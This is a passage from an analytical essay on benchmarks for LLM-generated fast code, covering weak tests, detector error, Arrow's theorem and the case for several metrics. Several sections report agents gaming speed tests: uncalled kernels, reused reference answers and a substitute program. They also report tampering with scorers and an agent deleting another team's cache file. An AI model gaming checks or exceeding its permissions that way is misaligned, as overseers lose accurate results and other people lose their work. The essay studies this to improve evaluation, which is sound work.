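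Weak tests are even more common in benchmarks of single functions. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined all 1,538 tasks in EffiBench, EvalPerf, Enamel and Mercury, each of which comes with a standard solution and a second one that is supposed to be faster. They ran both 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, and the second was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

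EffiBench accounts for 1,000 of these tasks, and according to Le and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its "fast" solutions. The share is still only 7% without EffiBench, so EffiBench alone does not explain the poor result. EvalPerf had the highest share, at 13.56%, probably because Liu and colleagues designed its inputs to be demanding.

Le and colleagues then compared the two solutions by hand in 308 of the tasks that showed no difference. They found no meaningful improvement in 99 of them. Most of these changes only renamed variables or reorganized the code, and in 15 cases the two solutions were identical. In the other 209, the second solution used a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests didn't reveal it.

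One of these tasks is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution checks every group of three, so its runtime grows with the cube of the list's length, while the fast solution's runtime grows only with the square. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which form just 20 groups of three, and a computer checks those almost instantly. With 1,000 numbers there would be about 166 million groups, and the difference in runtime would be obvious.

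To get better tests, Le and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent writes demanding inputs, a second diagnoses any tests that fail and a third repairs them. They applied it to 1,345 tasks on which the original tests had shown no significant difference. The new tests showed a significant difference on 24.01% of these tasks when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them and on 25.43% when GPT-4o did.

If the hand-checked sample is representative, roughly 900 of the 1,345 tasks contain a real improvement. The new tests detected about 340 at best, so they still missed more than half. Some of the missed improvements may be too small to matter, or may only help on inputs the agents didn't try.

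Le and colleagues also retested code by GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with stronger tests, which revealed significant improvements in 22.19% of the cases. The original tests were too weak to show whether models write faster code than the standard solution, so someone using them could have concluded that models rarely do.

### Speedups from gaming the test

Timing noise can raise or lower a score, but gaming nearly always raises it. Some gamed solutions interfere with the measurement, so the clock misses part of the work or the benchmark times different code. Others rely on particular features of the test inputs, such as a repeated value, and give wrong answers or no speedup on other inputs. A model can also delete a feature that the tests don't check, which makes the program faster but breaks it for some users.

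On KernelBench, the Stanford lab has seen models write a kernel but never call it, or submit one that does no work but still appears to give the right answer. METR discarded 17 solutions because it couldn't time them reliably. It removed another that was far too fast and had probably picked up the reference's answer from reused memory. The Stanford lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones, and recommends inspecting any high-scoring result.

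A few gamed results can dominate an average speedup. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13x for its own kernel-writing system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49x. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50x to 120x. If the averages are arithmetic means, three fake speedups of about 110x could account for the whole difference.

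Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI built a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, and estimates the runtime in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights during training. A kernel that only works for one input is likely to fail these tests. On robust-kbench, their system reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on the forward pass and smaller ones on the backward pass, which is more believable than a speedup of 120 times.

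Varied inputs don't catch every form of gaming, so GSO also uses an AI judge called HackDetector. Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's developers, describe how it works. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and written criteria for what counts as gaming. GPT-5 judges each model's patch several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

On average, the detector classified 30% of recent models' attempts across all GSO tasks as gamed. The correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts were gamed and still passed. For OpenAI's o3, that share was as high as 30%.

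Fewer gamed patches counted as successes when Shetty and Jain raised the required speedup. At GSO's official threshold of 95% of the expert's speedup, 1–5% of attempts were gamed and still passed. They take this to confirm that most of the exploits are crude tricks that can't match an expert's speedup.

That may be true, but the falling rate doesn't prove it. The rate is a share of all attempts, and a stricter threshold reduces both gamed and genuine successes. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts pass the tests, and 18 of those are gamed. At the official threshold, 8 attempts succeed, and 3 of those are gamed. The rate falls from 18% to 3%, but the gamed share of successes rises from 30% to 38%.

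The share of successes that come from gaming matters more for a leaderboard. When the best models scored below 10% on GSO, a few percentage points of gaming could make up much of a model's score. The leaderboard began to offer scores adjusted for gaming, and the adjustment moved o3 from second place to sixth.

### Auditing the outliers by hand

In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) relied more on human judgment. Their benchmark has 12 large C programs with deliberate performance problems. They tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, and a few of the first results were far higher than normal optimization could explain. An automated check flagged possible shortcuts, and an expert then reviewed the code, the measurement logs and the record of the agent's actions.

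The audit found gaming in seven of the 84 combinations of agent and task. In one, the agent got a 110-fold speedup by substituting something else for the program it was supposed to build. Cui and colleagues discarded that result, repeated the other six runs with stricter instructions, and kept the new speedups.

Agents using GPT-5.5 accounted for six of the seven cases, and one using Kimi-K2.6 accounted for the other. Cui and colleagues caution that these counts aren't a measured rate, because only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases and each agent attempted each task once. They also looked mainly at extreme results, so a trick that raised a speedup from 5 to 7 would probably have escaped notice.

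Leaving discarded or missing results out of an agent's average can change the ranking. Cui and colleagues average only the tasks where an agent has a valid result. GLM-5.1 has the highest geometric mean, 9.9, compared with 9.2 for GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold. But GLM-5.1's average leaves out two tasks where it has no valid result and every agent's speedup was small. On the nine tasks where both have a valid result, the geometric mean is 13.7 for GPT-5.5 and 9.8 for GLM-5.1.

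The audit also shows how hard it can be to define gaming. Engineers often measure how people use a program and then optimize it for that use. An agent that studies the benchmark's workload and tailors the code to it is doing something similar. Cui and colleagues propose counting a speedup only if it persists with a different but equivalent workload or test data.

This rule is sensible for a benchmark of general skill but may be too strict for some users. A company that runs the same calculation on the same type of data every night could benefit from code that is fast only for that data. It would still need correct answers, so a program that just returns hard-coded expected outputs would be useless to it. Cui and colleagues accept that specialization can be sound engineering, and recommend that the task description state how general the solution must be.

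### Cheating rates for current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The other rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

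| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large could easily change a ranking if they carried over to benchmarks of fast code, but the test's scenarios cover a much wider range of behavior. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. The test also counts tampering with the scorer, which is closer to gaming a speed benchmark.

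A model that leaves other teams' files alone might still exploit a flaw in a timing test, especially if it fails to detect that the result is invalid. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the model's speedups are false. Estimating that requires checking its patches on the benchmark in question.

### Errors in the detectors

Every rate of gaming depends on a detector that makes mistakes. If a share r of attempts is gamed, and the detector catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, the measured rate is

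$$m = rs + (1-r)f$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of gamed attempts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 30% of attempts are gamed, it flags 27.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 1% are gamed, it flags 5.75%, and about six in seven of those are honest. Such a detector can show that gaming is common but be useless for comparing two models that rarely do it.

A low measured rate shows that false alarms are rare, but not how many cases the test missed. Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its test wrongly flagged at most about 0.8% of that model's honest runs.

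Shetty and Jain tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. This helps reduce false alarms, but finding missed cases requires checking patches that the detector cleared. The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own AI monitor, which looks for cheating in several kinds of test. The institute tried to measure how often the monitor misses cheating by running it on examples that people had already identified. It presents the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

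Taking a majority vote helps only if the errors are independent. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 94% of the time. But HackDetector gets every verdict on a patch from the same model, GPT-5. If GPT-5 makes the same error in analyzing the code each time, all the votes will agree on the wrong answer. The detector's "confidence" is the share of votes for the majority verdict, so it measures consistency, not accuracy.

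AI judges also struggle with fast code. Lange and colleagues trained prompts for three AI verifiers that look for errors in kernels before the kernels run on a GPU. The verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical correctness. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the kernels were correct. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, so the true accuracy for numerical correctness could plausibly be from about 55% to 85%. Such verifiers can save time by rejecting bad kernels early, but actual tests are still needed to determine which kernels are correct.

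*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known exploits in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can check whether the agent used one. This makes detection much more reliable, and it would suit a benchmark of fast code, which could plant a flaw in its timing. However, the method only measures how often agents use the planted exploits. A model that ignores them might still find one that the benchmark's builders don't know about.

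Detector errors can also change a leaderboard. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate successes, the leader in GSO's April results would lose credit for about two tasks. Second and third place were one task apart, so a single false alarm could tie them.

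## The argument for several metrics

A leaderboard with no gamed patches and no timing errors would still describe only one property of the code. The argument for reporting several metrics has four premises:

1. Good code has several qualities, and a program can have one without the others.
2. A single number fixes a trade-off between those qualities, and users want different trade-offs.
3. Metrics stop separating the best systems at different times.
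4. A system that games one metric tends to give itself away on another.

If the first two are true, no single ranking suits every user. The other two concern how long a benchmark stays useful and how far to trust it, so the argument still holds if one of them is false.

The best-known early example of this approach is HELM, which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford released in 2022. They scored 30 language models on accuracy and six other measures: calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They wanted to make trade-offs visible and to stop developers from neglecting everything except accuracy. (Efficiency in HELM meant how fast the model itself answers, not how fast its code runs.)

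### Correct, fast, compact and readable

Faster code sometimes needs more memory. A function that stores its past results can skip repeated work, but the stored results take up space. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both. It built 102 tasks from past improvements to the Python libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, and recorded each patch's runtime, peak memory use and average memory use during the run. It ignored any change that wasn't clearly larger than the measurement noise.

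The experts' patches improved runtime on 93.1% of the tasks and peak memory on 70.6%. So on at least 22.5% of the tasks, the expert's patch made the code faster without detectably reducing peak memory.

Six AI models first attempted the tasks in a single reply. When given the files that the expert had changed, the best model passed the correctness tests on 79.4% of tasks. Three of the models also worked as agents that could explore the repository and run commands, and they passed on 84% to 94%. Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that exploration improved correctness but not performance, but the share of tasks with a detectable change in runtime did rise for all three models, from 2–13% to 15–18%. Still, more than four fifths of the agents' correct patches made no detectable difference to runtime, and hardly any saved memory.

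The results for GPU kernels are similar. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of generating kernels on 176 tasks, and 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than standard PyTorch. That share ranged from 18% on one type of GPU to 76% on another. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) cites an extreme case from another study, in which a kernel passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran 300 times slower than PyTorch. The paper also proposes measuring the share of a real model's runtime that generated kernels could replace, since that share limits how much they can speed up the whole model.

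Metrics can also seem to conflict when a system has simply solved more tasks, since this can lower an average taken only over correct solutions. GEAK, one of the systems in KernelBenchX, revises its kernels over several rounds. Its share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup of those kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Wang and colleagues explain that the newly repaired kernels lowered the average because they were slower than the ones that already worked, with an average speedup of only 1.16 after the first revision. A user would be better off with the later kernels, since the average over all 176 tasks rises from about 1.11 to 1.14 if each unsolved task counts as a speedup of 1.

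*COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) measured code quality as well as correctness and efficiency. Three models attempted each of 50 programming contest problems many times. Correctness was the share of ordinary tests passed, and efficiency was the share of tests with very large inputs passed within a time limit. A commercial code analyzer rated quality, which covers things like duplication, long functions and deep nesting.

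| Average score | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 |

Across individual solutions, correctness and efficiency had a correlation of 0.655. Some of that is probably due to the test design, since a program with wrong answers tends to fail both the correctness and efficiency tests. Quality had almost no correlation with either (0.089 and 0.022).

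Correctness and efficiency rank these three models in the same order, but the gaps differ in size. Claude Opus 4 is 23 points behind o4-mini-high on correctness and 58 behind on efficiency. Quality changes the order and puts o4-mini-high last. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may show a different pattern across the metrics.

In real projects, the usual measure of success is whether the maintainers accept a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that coding agents had proposed to 582 open-source repositories. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes on which they had reached a decision. Acceptance was more closely related to the agent's history than to the evidence for the fix. Maintainers accepted 37% of fixes from agents new to the repository and 70% from agents with at least 20 earlier merges there. Fixes with a performance test were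 accepted no more often than fixes without one.

Qi and colleagues then reran 30 merged fixes on three sizes of workload. Eighteen brought a real improvement and matched any speedup the agent had claimed, three improved the code by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. They also reran 23 rejected fixes, and only six delivered the claimed speedup. Comparing the two groups can't show whether maintainers recognize good fixes because, as Qi and colleagues point out, they chose and tested the groups differently. The 30 merged fixes weren't a random sample, but the nine failures are enough to show that maintainers sometimes accept fixes that don't make code significantly faster.

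All of this supports the first premise. Correctness and speed are somewhat correlated, but memory use, readability and acceptance by maintainers each provide information that a speed score leaves out.

### Different users, different trade-offs

Suppose program A finishes a job in 2 seconds and needs 8 GB of memory, while program B takes 3 seconds and needs 1 GB. Someone waiting for a single result should choose A. A company with a 64-core server and 64 GB of memory should choose B, because the server can run either 8 copies of A at once, which finish 4 jobs per second, or 64 copies of B, which finish about 21. A benchmark that measures only runtime would rank A first for both users.

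Measuring cost creates the same kind of disagreement. Senior SWE-Bench counts a task as solved if the code passes the tests and also meets standards for clean code. In July, three models tied with 33 solved tasks each, but only 13 tasks were common to all three. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) also reports what each model's output cost.

| Model | Tasks solved | Output cost per task | Output cost per solved task |
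|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.7% | $2.98 | $8.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | $1.80 | $5.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7% | $0.99 | $2.85 |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.1% | $0.09 | $0.43 |

Each of the tied models is the best choice for some users. GPT-5.6 Sol is the cheapest. Claude Fable 5 is the most reliable, since it solved the most tasks in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 passes the tests most often, on 62.1% of tasks, when code quality is ignored.

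Cost per solved task also involves a trade-off, because it includes no cost for a failed task beyond the tokens. MiniMax M3 is the clear winner on this metric, but the result can change if a person has to do every task that the model fails. If each of those tasks costs h dollars, the average cost per task is the model's cost plus h times its failure rate. That is 0.99 + 0.653h for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 + 0.789h for MiniMax M3. The two are equal when h is about $6.60. An hour of an engineer's time costs far more than that, so most companies would save money with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it costs almost seven times as much per solved task.

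A single number can also hide how often a system succeeds. In SWE-Opt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working as an agent had an average speedup of 25.3, compared with 15.5 for the experts. But the model's average covers only the 15 tasks where its patch had a detectable effect, while the experts' average covers 95 tasks. A few huge gains also dominate the model's average.

Correctness is an exception to the second premise. Almost nobody wants a faster program that gives wrong answers, so correctness works better as a requirement than as something to weigh against speed. Users do differ in how they weigh the other qualities.

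### When each metric stops separating systems

On any set of tasks, easy requirements stop distinguishing models before hard requirements do. On GSO, for example, correctness distinguished the first models, but nearly every patch was correct by the time Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* has a newer example. Its agents write a program and then extend it repeatedly as the requirements change, for a total of 196 checkpoints in 36 projects. The main metrics are the share of checkpoints on which the core tests pass and the "strict" share on which every test passes, including those for all earlier checkpoints. The site also lists the cost and the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. The nine highest-placed runs, from models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, have these ranges:

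| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Strict solve rate | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Core solve rate | 65.8% | 74.0% |
| Wasteful or duplicated lines | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| Cost per checkpoint | $0.91 | $7.91 |

The highest and lowest strict scores differ by 3.6 points, which is about one standard error for the difference between two models at this level. The true error is larger because checkpoints in the same project depend on each other. The strict solve rate therefore can't rank these runs, even though every run fails more than 80% of the checkpoints. The costs differ almost ninefold, so a buyer can still learn a lot from the table.

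The same thing happens across benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tracked the best scores on five well-known tests and found that they passed 90% at different times. Krakauer calls the set of informative tests a "moving battery". Because the set changes, it is hard to compare models from different years.

The third premise is right, but it implies less than it seems to. A metric can be uninformative because nearly all models score too low, as well as because nearly all score too high. Peak memory in SWE-Opt currently gives almost no information about which model is best, since no model had a detectable effect on more than 2 of the 102 tasks. New metrics also don't replace an audit of the tasks, because metrics computed on the same tasks are affected by the same defects. If a quarter of the tasks have tests that no correct patch can pass, then correctness, the share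 of tasks where the model matches the expert and the share where it saves memory all have a ceiling of 75%.

### Catching one metric's exploits with another

A second metric helps detect gaming only if the exploit doesn't also improve the score on that metric. A program that returns a stored answer instead of computing it will run faster, use less memory and consume less electricity. Its scores on all three measures of resource use would improve, but it would fail a correctness test on fresh inputs.

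For each of the 30 merged fixes they reran, Qi and colleagues generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new code. Fourteen fixes changed the program's behavior in a way that the agent's description didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs that the function was supposed to handle. One fix replaced a linear search with a binary search that was 4.8 times faster on 600 keys but missed a key when the keys had been inserted in descending order.

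The rejected fixes included similar cases. One sped up a tool that finds the buttons and links on a web page by a factor of 1.19, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 on the test page. Another reduced the number of screen updates in a terminal program by 75% when data arrived in bursts, but the screen froze for four seconds when data arrived in a steady stream.

These were mostly honest mistakes rather than attempts to game a test, and no benchmark was involved. They are still relevant because a shortcut that breaks the program produces the same timing whether or not the agent intended it. In 17 of the 28 fixes where the agents' own tests could run on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they couldn't have shown whether the fix did anything.

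Measuring the complete program is another independent check. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs unit tests on each generated kernel and also measures the accuracy and response time of the whole AI model that uses it. A kernel that skips part of its work might pass a weak unit test and still lower the model's accuracy.

The fourth premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Gaming tends to show in metrics that depend on different inputs, different measuring tools or a larger part of the program. Adding more metrics of the same kind gives a false sense of security. For example, GSO's estimate that 18% of attempts were gamed and still passed the tests would hardly fall if the benchmark also recorded memory use.

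### The objection that one factor explains most scores

If models that do well on one metric do well on all of them, a single number loses little information. There is a lot of evidence for a general factor in benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories.

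Researchers often summarize such data with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation, and every benchmark, including GSO, has a positive weight in it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the related method of factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models released years apart.

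The objection is convincing for comparisons across years, but much less so for the choice between current models. Suppose each of two metrics equals a model's general ability plus an independent part specific to that metric. If general ability has variance $\sigma_g^2$ and each specific part has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between the metrics is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

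With $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, the correlation between metrics is 0.75 across a collection of old and new models whose general ability varies a lot, say $\sigma_g^2 = 3$. If only the latest models are compared and $\sigma_g^2$ is 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though the metrics are the same. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures, since models far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

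Krakauer reports such a change over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This is weak evidence because the first group has only eight models and the second only four.

Even with a rank correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks rank nearly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders if the scores are roughly normally distributed. GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test how well models write fast code, disagree on 9 of 28 pairs.

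Most of the benchmarks in these studies test whether a model can do a task. They provide little information about how different properties of the same code relate to each other, and COMPASS found that readability was almost unrelated to the other properties. Even across benchmarks, Epoch AI found a possible second component, though it was barely significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and most of them are Claude models. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialized model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its field. A system built only to write GPU kernels would be an example.

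### The objection that developers will pick the flattering metric

Reporting more metrics gives each model more chances to come first. Suppose five models are equally good, and chance alone decides which one leads on each metric. A given model has a 20% chance of leading on a single metric, but a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of leading on at least one of six independent metrics, and its developer can announce that result. In the SlopCode Bench table, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict solve rate, GPT-5.6 Sol passes the most checkpoints when earlier ones don't count, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the best core solve rate.

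Selective reporting is a real problem, but having one official metric doesn't prevent it, because developers already choose which benchmarks to mention. A benchmark's builders also have to choose one scoring rule out of many, and on SWE-fficiency a different floor value would have put another model first. A fixed set of metrics makes selective reporting easier to spot, as long as the maintainers publish all of them for every system. If a company then quotes only its memory score, readers can look up the runtime. This protection disappears when developers run the tests themselves and choose which results to publish.

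### The objection that every ranking needs weights

Someone who has to pick one model must eventually combine the metrics, and there may be no fair way to do it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each metric as a voter that ranks the models. They give this example from HELM's version of a formal logic test, where higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better:

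| Model | Accuracy | Time | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so a majority vote among the three metrics produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles using different combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics, and found at least one in 51 of the test's 57 subjects.

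Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model to the comparison can then change the order of two others. In a history test, adding Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results had changed. This happened in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that difficulties like these are unavoidable. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if every metric ranks one model above another, the overall ranking must too. Second, the overall order of two models must depend only on how the metrics rank those two. Third, no single metric may always determine the overall ranking.

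*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks that combine rankings from many tasks, with the tasks as voters. The paper also examines 18 existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about the models, the more its overall ranking shifted in response to trivial changes. By analogy, metrics that disagree a lot would also produce a less stable ranking, even though their disagreement is what makes them worth having.

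None of this favors a single metric. Ranking models by speed alone meets the theorem's other conditions but violates the last one, because speed then decides everything. That will satisfy only users who care about nothing but speed. Even with a single metric, results from different tasks still have to be combined, and there are many ways to average speedups.

Arrow's theorem also covers only rules that use rankings and ignore the size of the differences. Runtime, memory and money have units, so a user can set an exchange rate between them. In the earlier example, program A uses one processor core for 2 seconds with 8 GB of memory, and program B uses one for 3 seconds with 1 GB. If a core costs 1 unit per second and a gigabyte costs b units per second, A costs 2(1 + 8b) and B costs 3(1 + b). B is cheaper whenever b is above 1/13, or about 0.08. Each user can set b from their own bill, as long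 as the benchmark reports runtime and memory separately.

Severe conflicts are also less common than one might expect from the theorem. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on all 57 subjects, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Majority voting always gave a consistent ranking with three accuracy metrics, but did so only 80.84% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which is closer to the situation for fast code.

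When there is no consistent ranking, they suggest checking whether one model beats each of the others. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let the user choose from that shortlist. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. A shortlist is less satisfying than a ranking, but it accurately reflects the conflict between the metrics.

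### The objection that extra metrics add noise and expense

Each additional metric adds another chance of a false discovery. If two models are equally good and someone tests six independent metrics at the usual 95% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. The standard correction divides the permitted error rate by six, so each difference has to exceed about 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. For two models near 30% on GSO's 102 tasks, the gap needed for significance rises from 13 percentage points to 17. Choosing one main metric before the test avoids most of this increase, because evaluators then use the others only to explain the result.

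Some metrics cost more to measure than others. A single run can provide runtime, peak memory and token cost, but measuring reliability takes repeated attempts. Ehrenberg ran every agent three times, and the top models at every available effort level, for a total of tens of thousands of long runs. Measuring code quality also requires a grader. Senior SWE-Bench averages scores from two AI models, which makes the grades more consistent but adds to the cost.

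A noisy metric is most harmful when it is averaged with other metrics. If quality grades vary a lot between runs, a combined score of speed and quality will also vary, which makes a precise measurement of speed less useful. Reporting the two separately keeps the speed score precise.

### The objection that developers can train for every metric

Once a set of metrics is public, developers can optimize for all of them. This is good if the metrics cover what users want, because a model that has learned to write correct, fast and compact code is better, whatever its developer's motive. But no set of metrics covers everything, and the qualities that nobody measures may suffer. For example, a model trained for speed and memory might write code that no engineer can maintain.

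How serious this is depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one deep underlying ability, so that progress on one task brings progress on the others, or that the abilities may be separate and developers are working on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. If there is one underlying ability, training for the published metrics would also improve the unpublished ones. If the abilities are separate, every gain needs its own work, and an unmeasured quality can stay poor while all the scores on the leaderboard improve. Epoch AI sees the Claude models' distinctive profile as a little evidence that the abilities are separate.

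This objection limits the argument. Using several metrics makes it harder for a system to score well without writing good code, but that advantage fades as developers learn to satisfy them all. Testing on private workloads, or measuring a quality that developers didn't know about in advance, provides a check that a longer list of public metrics can't.

### When one number is enough

The objections barely weaken the first two premises. Code can be good in one respect and poor in another, and users weigh these qualities differently. The third premise holds for metrics that are neither too easy nor too hard for current systems, and the fourth only for metrics with different weaknesses. Even with these limits, the premises justify publishing several metrics for a benchmark that many people will use for different purposes, though they don't show that everyone needs all of them.

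A single number works well for tracking general progress over several years. Old and new models differ so much that most metrics rank them the same way, and an index like Epoch AI's can still track progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

A single score is also enough for someone whose priorities are fixed. A company that knows what it pays for processors and memory can rank correct programs by total cost. An engineer writing software for a device with 2 GB of memory can reject every program that needs more and choose the fastest of the rest. An automatic search that picks one of a hundred candidate kernels also needs a single score, although it should first discard any that fail the correctness tests.

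A single speed score can also be enough to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's pass marks served this purpose until its models reached them. If a model misses such a mark, the conclusion is the same however compact or readable its code is.

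## How to design and report a set of metrics

The SWE-fficiency results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show how much a comparison can depend on the metric. Chen and colleagues give four readings of the same patches:

| Metric | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score (harmonic mean, floor 0.001) | 0.157 | 0.102 | GPT-5 |
| Harmonic mean with the floor at 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.888 | Gemini 3 Pro |
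| Median speedup ratio | 0.950 | 0.993 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Tasks on which it beat the expert (of 498) | 228 | 235 | Gemini 3 Pro |

The official scores make GPT-5 look about 50% better than Gemini 3 Pro. Each score is 498 divided by a sum over the tasks, which is about 3,170 for GPT-5 and 4,863 for Gemini 3 Pro. Two tasks at the floor add more to that sum than the difference of 1,693, so GPT-5 would have scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro if it had hit the floor on two of the tasks where it matched the expert.

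The gaps in Gemini 3 Pro's favor are also small. It beat the expert on 235 tasks and GPT-5 did so on 228, a difference of 1.4 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.2 points. The medians don't clearly differ either. With 498 tasks, the 95% interval for a median runs from roughly the 227th to the 272nd highest ratio. Because GPT-5 beat the expert on 228 tasks, its interval extends to just above 1 and includes Gemini 3 Pro's median of 0.993.

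The two models therefore look about equally good on typical SWE-fficiency tasks. GPT-5 lost less on the most expensive tasks, but a second attempt at those tasks could change that. Ma and colleagues argue that differences in their ranking reflect real gaps in ability, but the repeat runs they cite only retimed the same patches.

GSO gives stronger evidence of a difference. Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of GSO's 102 tasks and GPT-5 solved 7, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is better at matching experts on GSO's tasks, but it doesn't settle which model is better on SWE-fficiency's.

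### One question and one headline metric

In the table above, choosing the metric after seeing the results amounts to choosing the winner. A benchmark's developers should therefore decide what question the headline score answers before they test any models:

| Question | Suitable headline metric |
|---|---|
| How often does the system match an expert? | Share of tasks at 95% or more of the expert's speed |
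| How good is a typical patch? | Median speedup ratio |
| How much is lost on the worst tasks? | Harmonic mean of the ratios with a low floor |
| How much faster is a known mix of programs? | Total old runtime divided by total new runtime |

They also need to fix the threshold, the floor value and the treatment of failed patches, since each of these can change the order.

The share of tasks that reach a set speed is a good default for a public leaderboard with many kinds of users, as long as the best systems score in the middle of the range. No single task can dominate it, and its error is easy to calculate. If nearly every system scores close to 0% or 100%, the developers can move the threshold or use the median instead.

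Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of very long software tasks. Its headline score is the mean over five trials per task, averaged across all tasks. The site also reports the best and worst trials, scores for each field, cost and running time. Someone who needs a dependable system can look at the worst trial without disputing the choice of headline score.

### Companions that can fail separately

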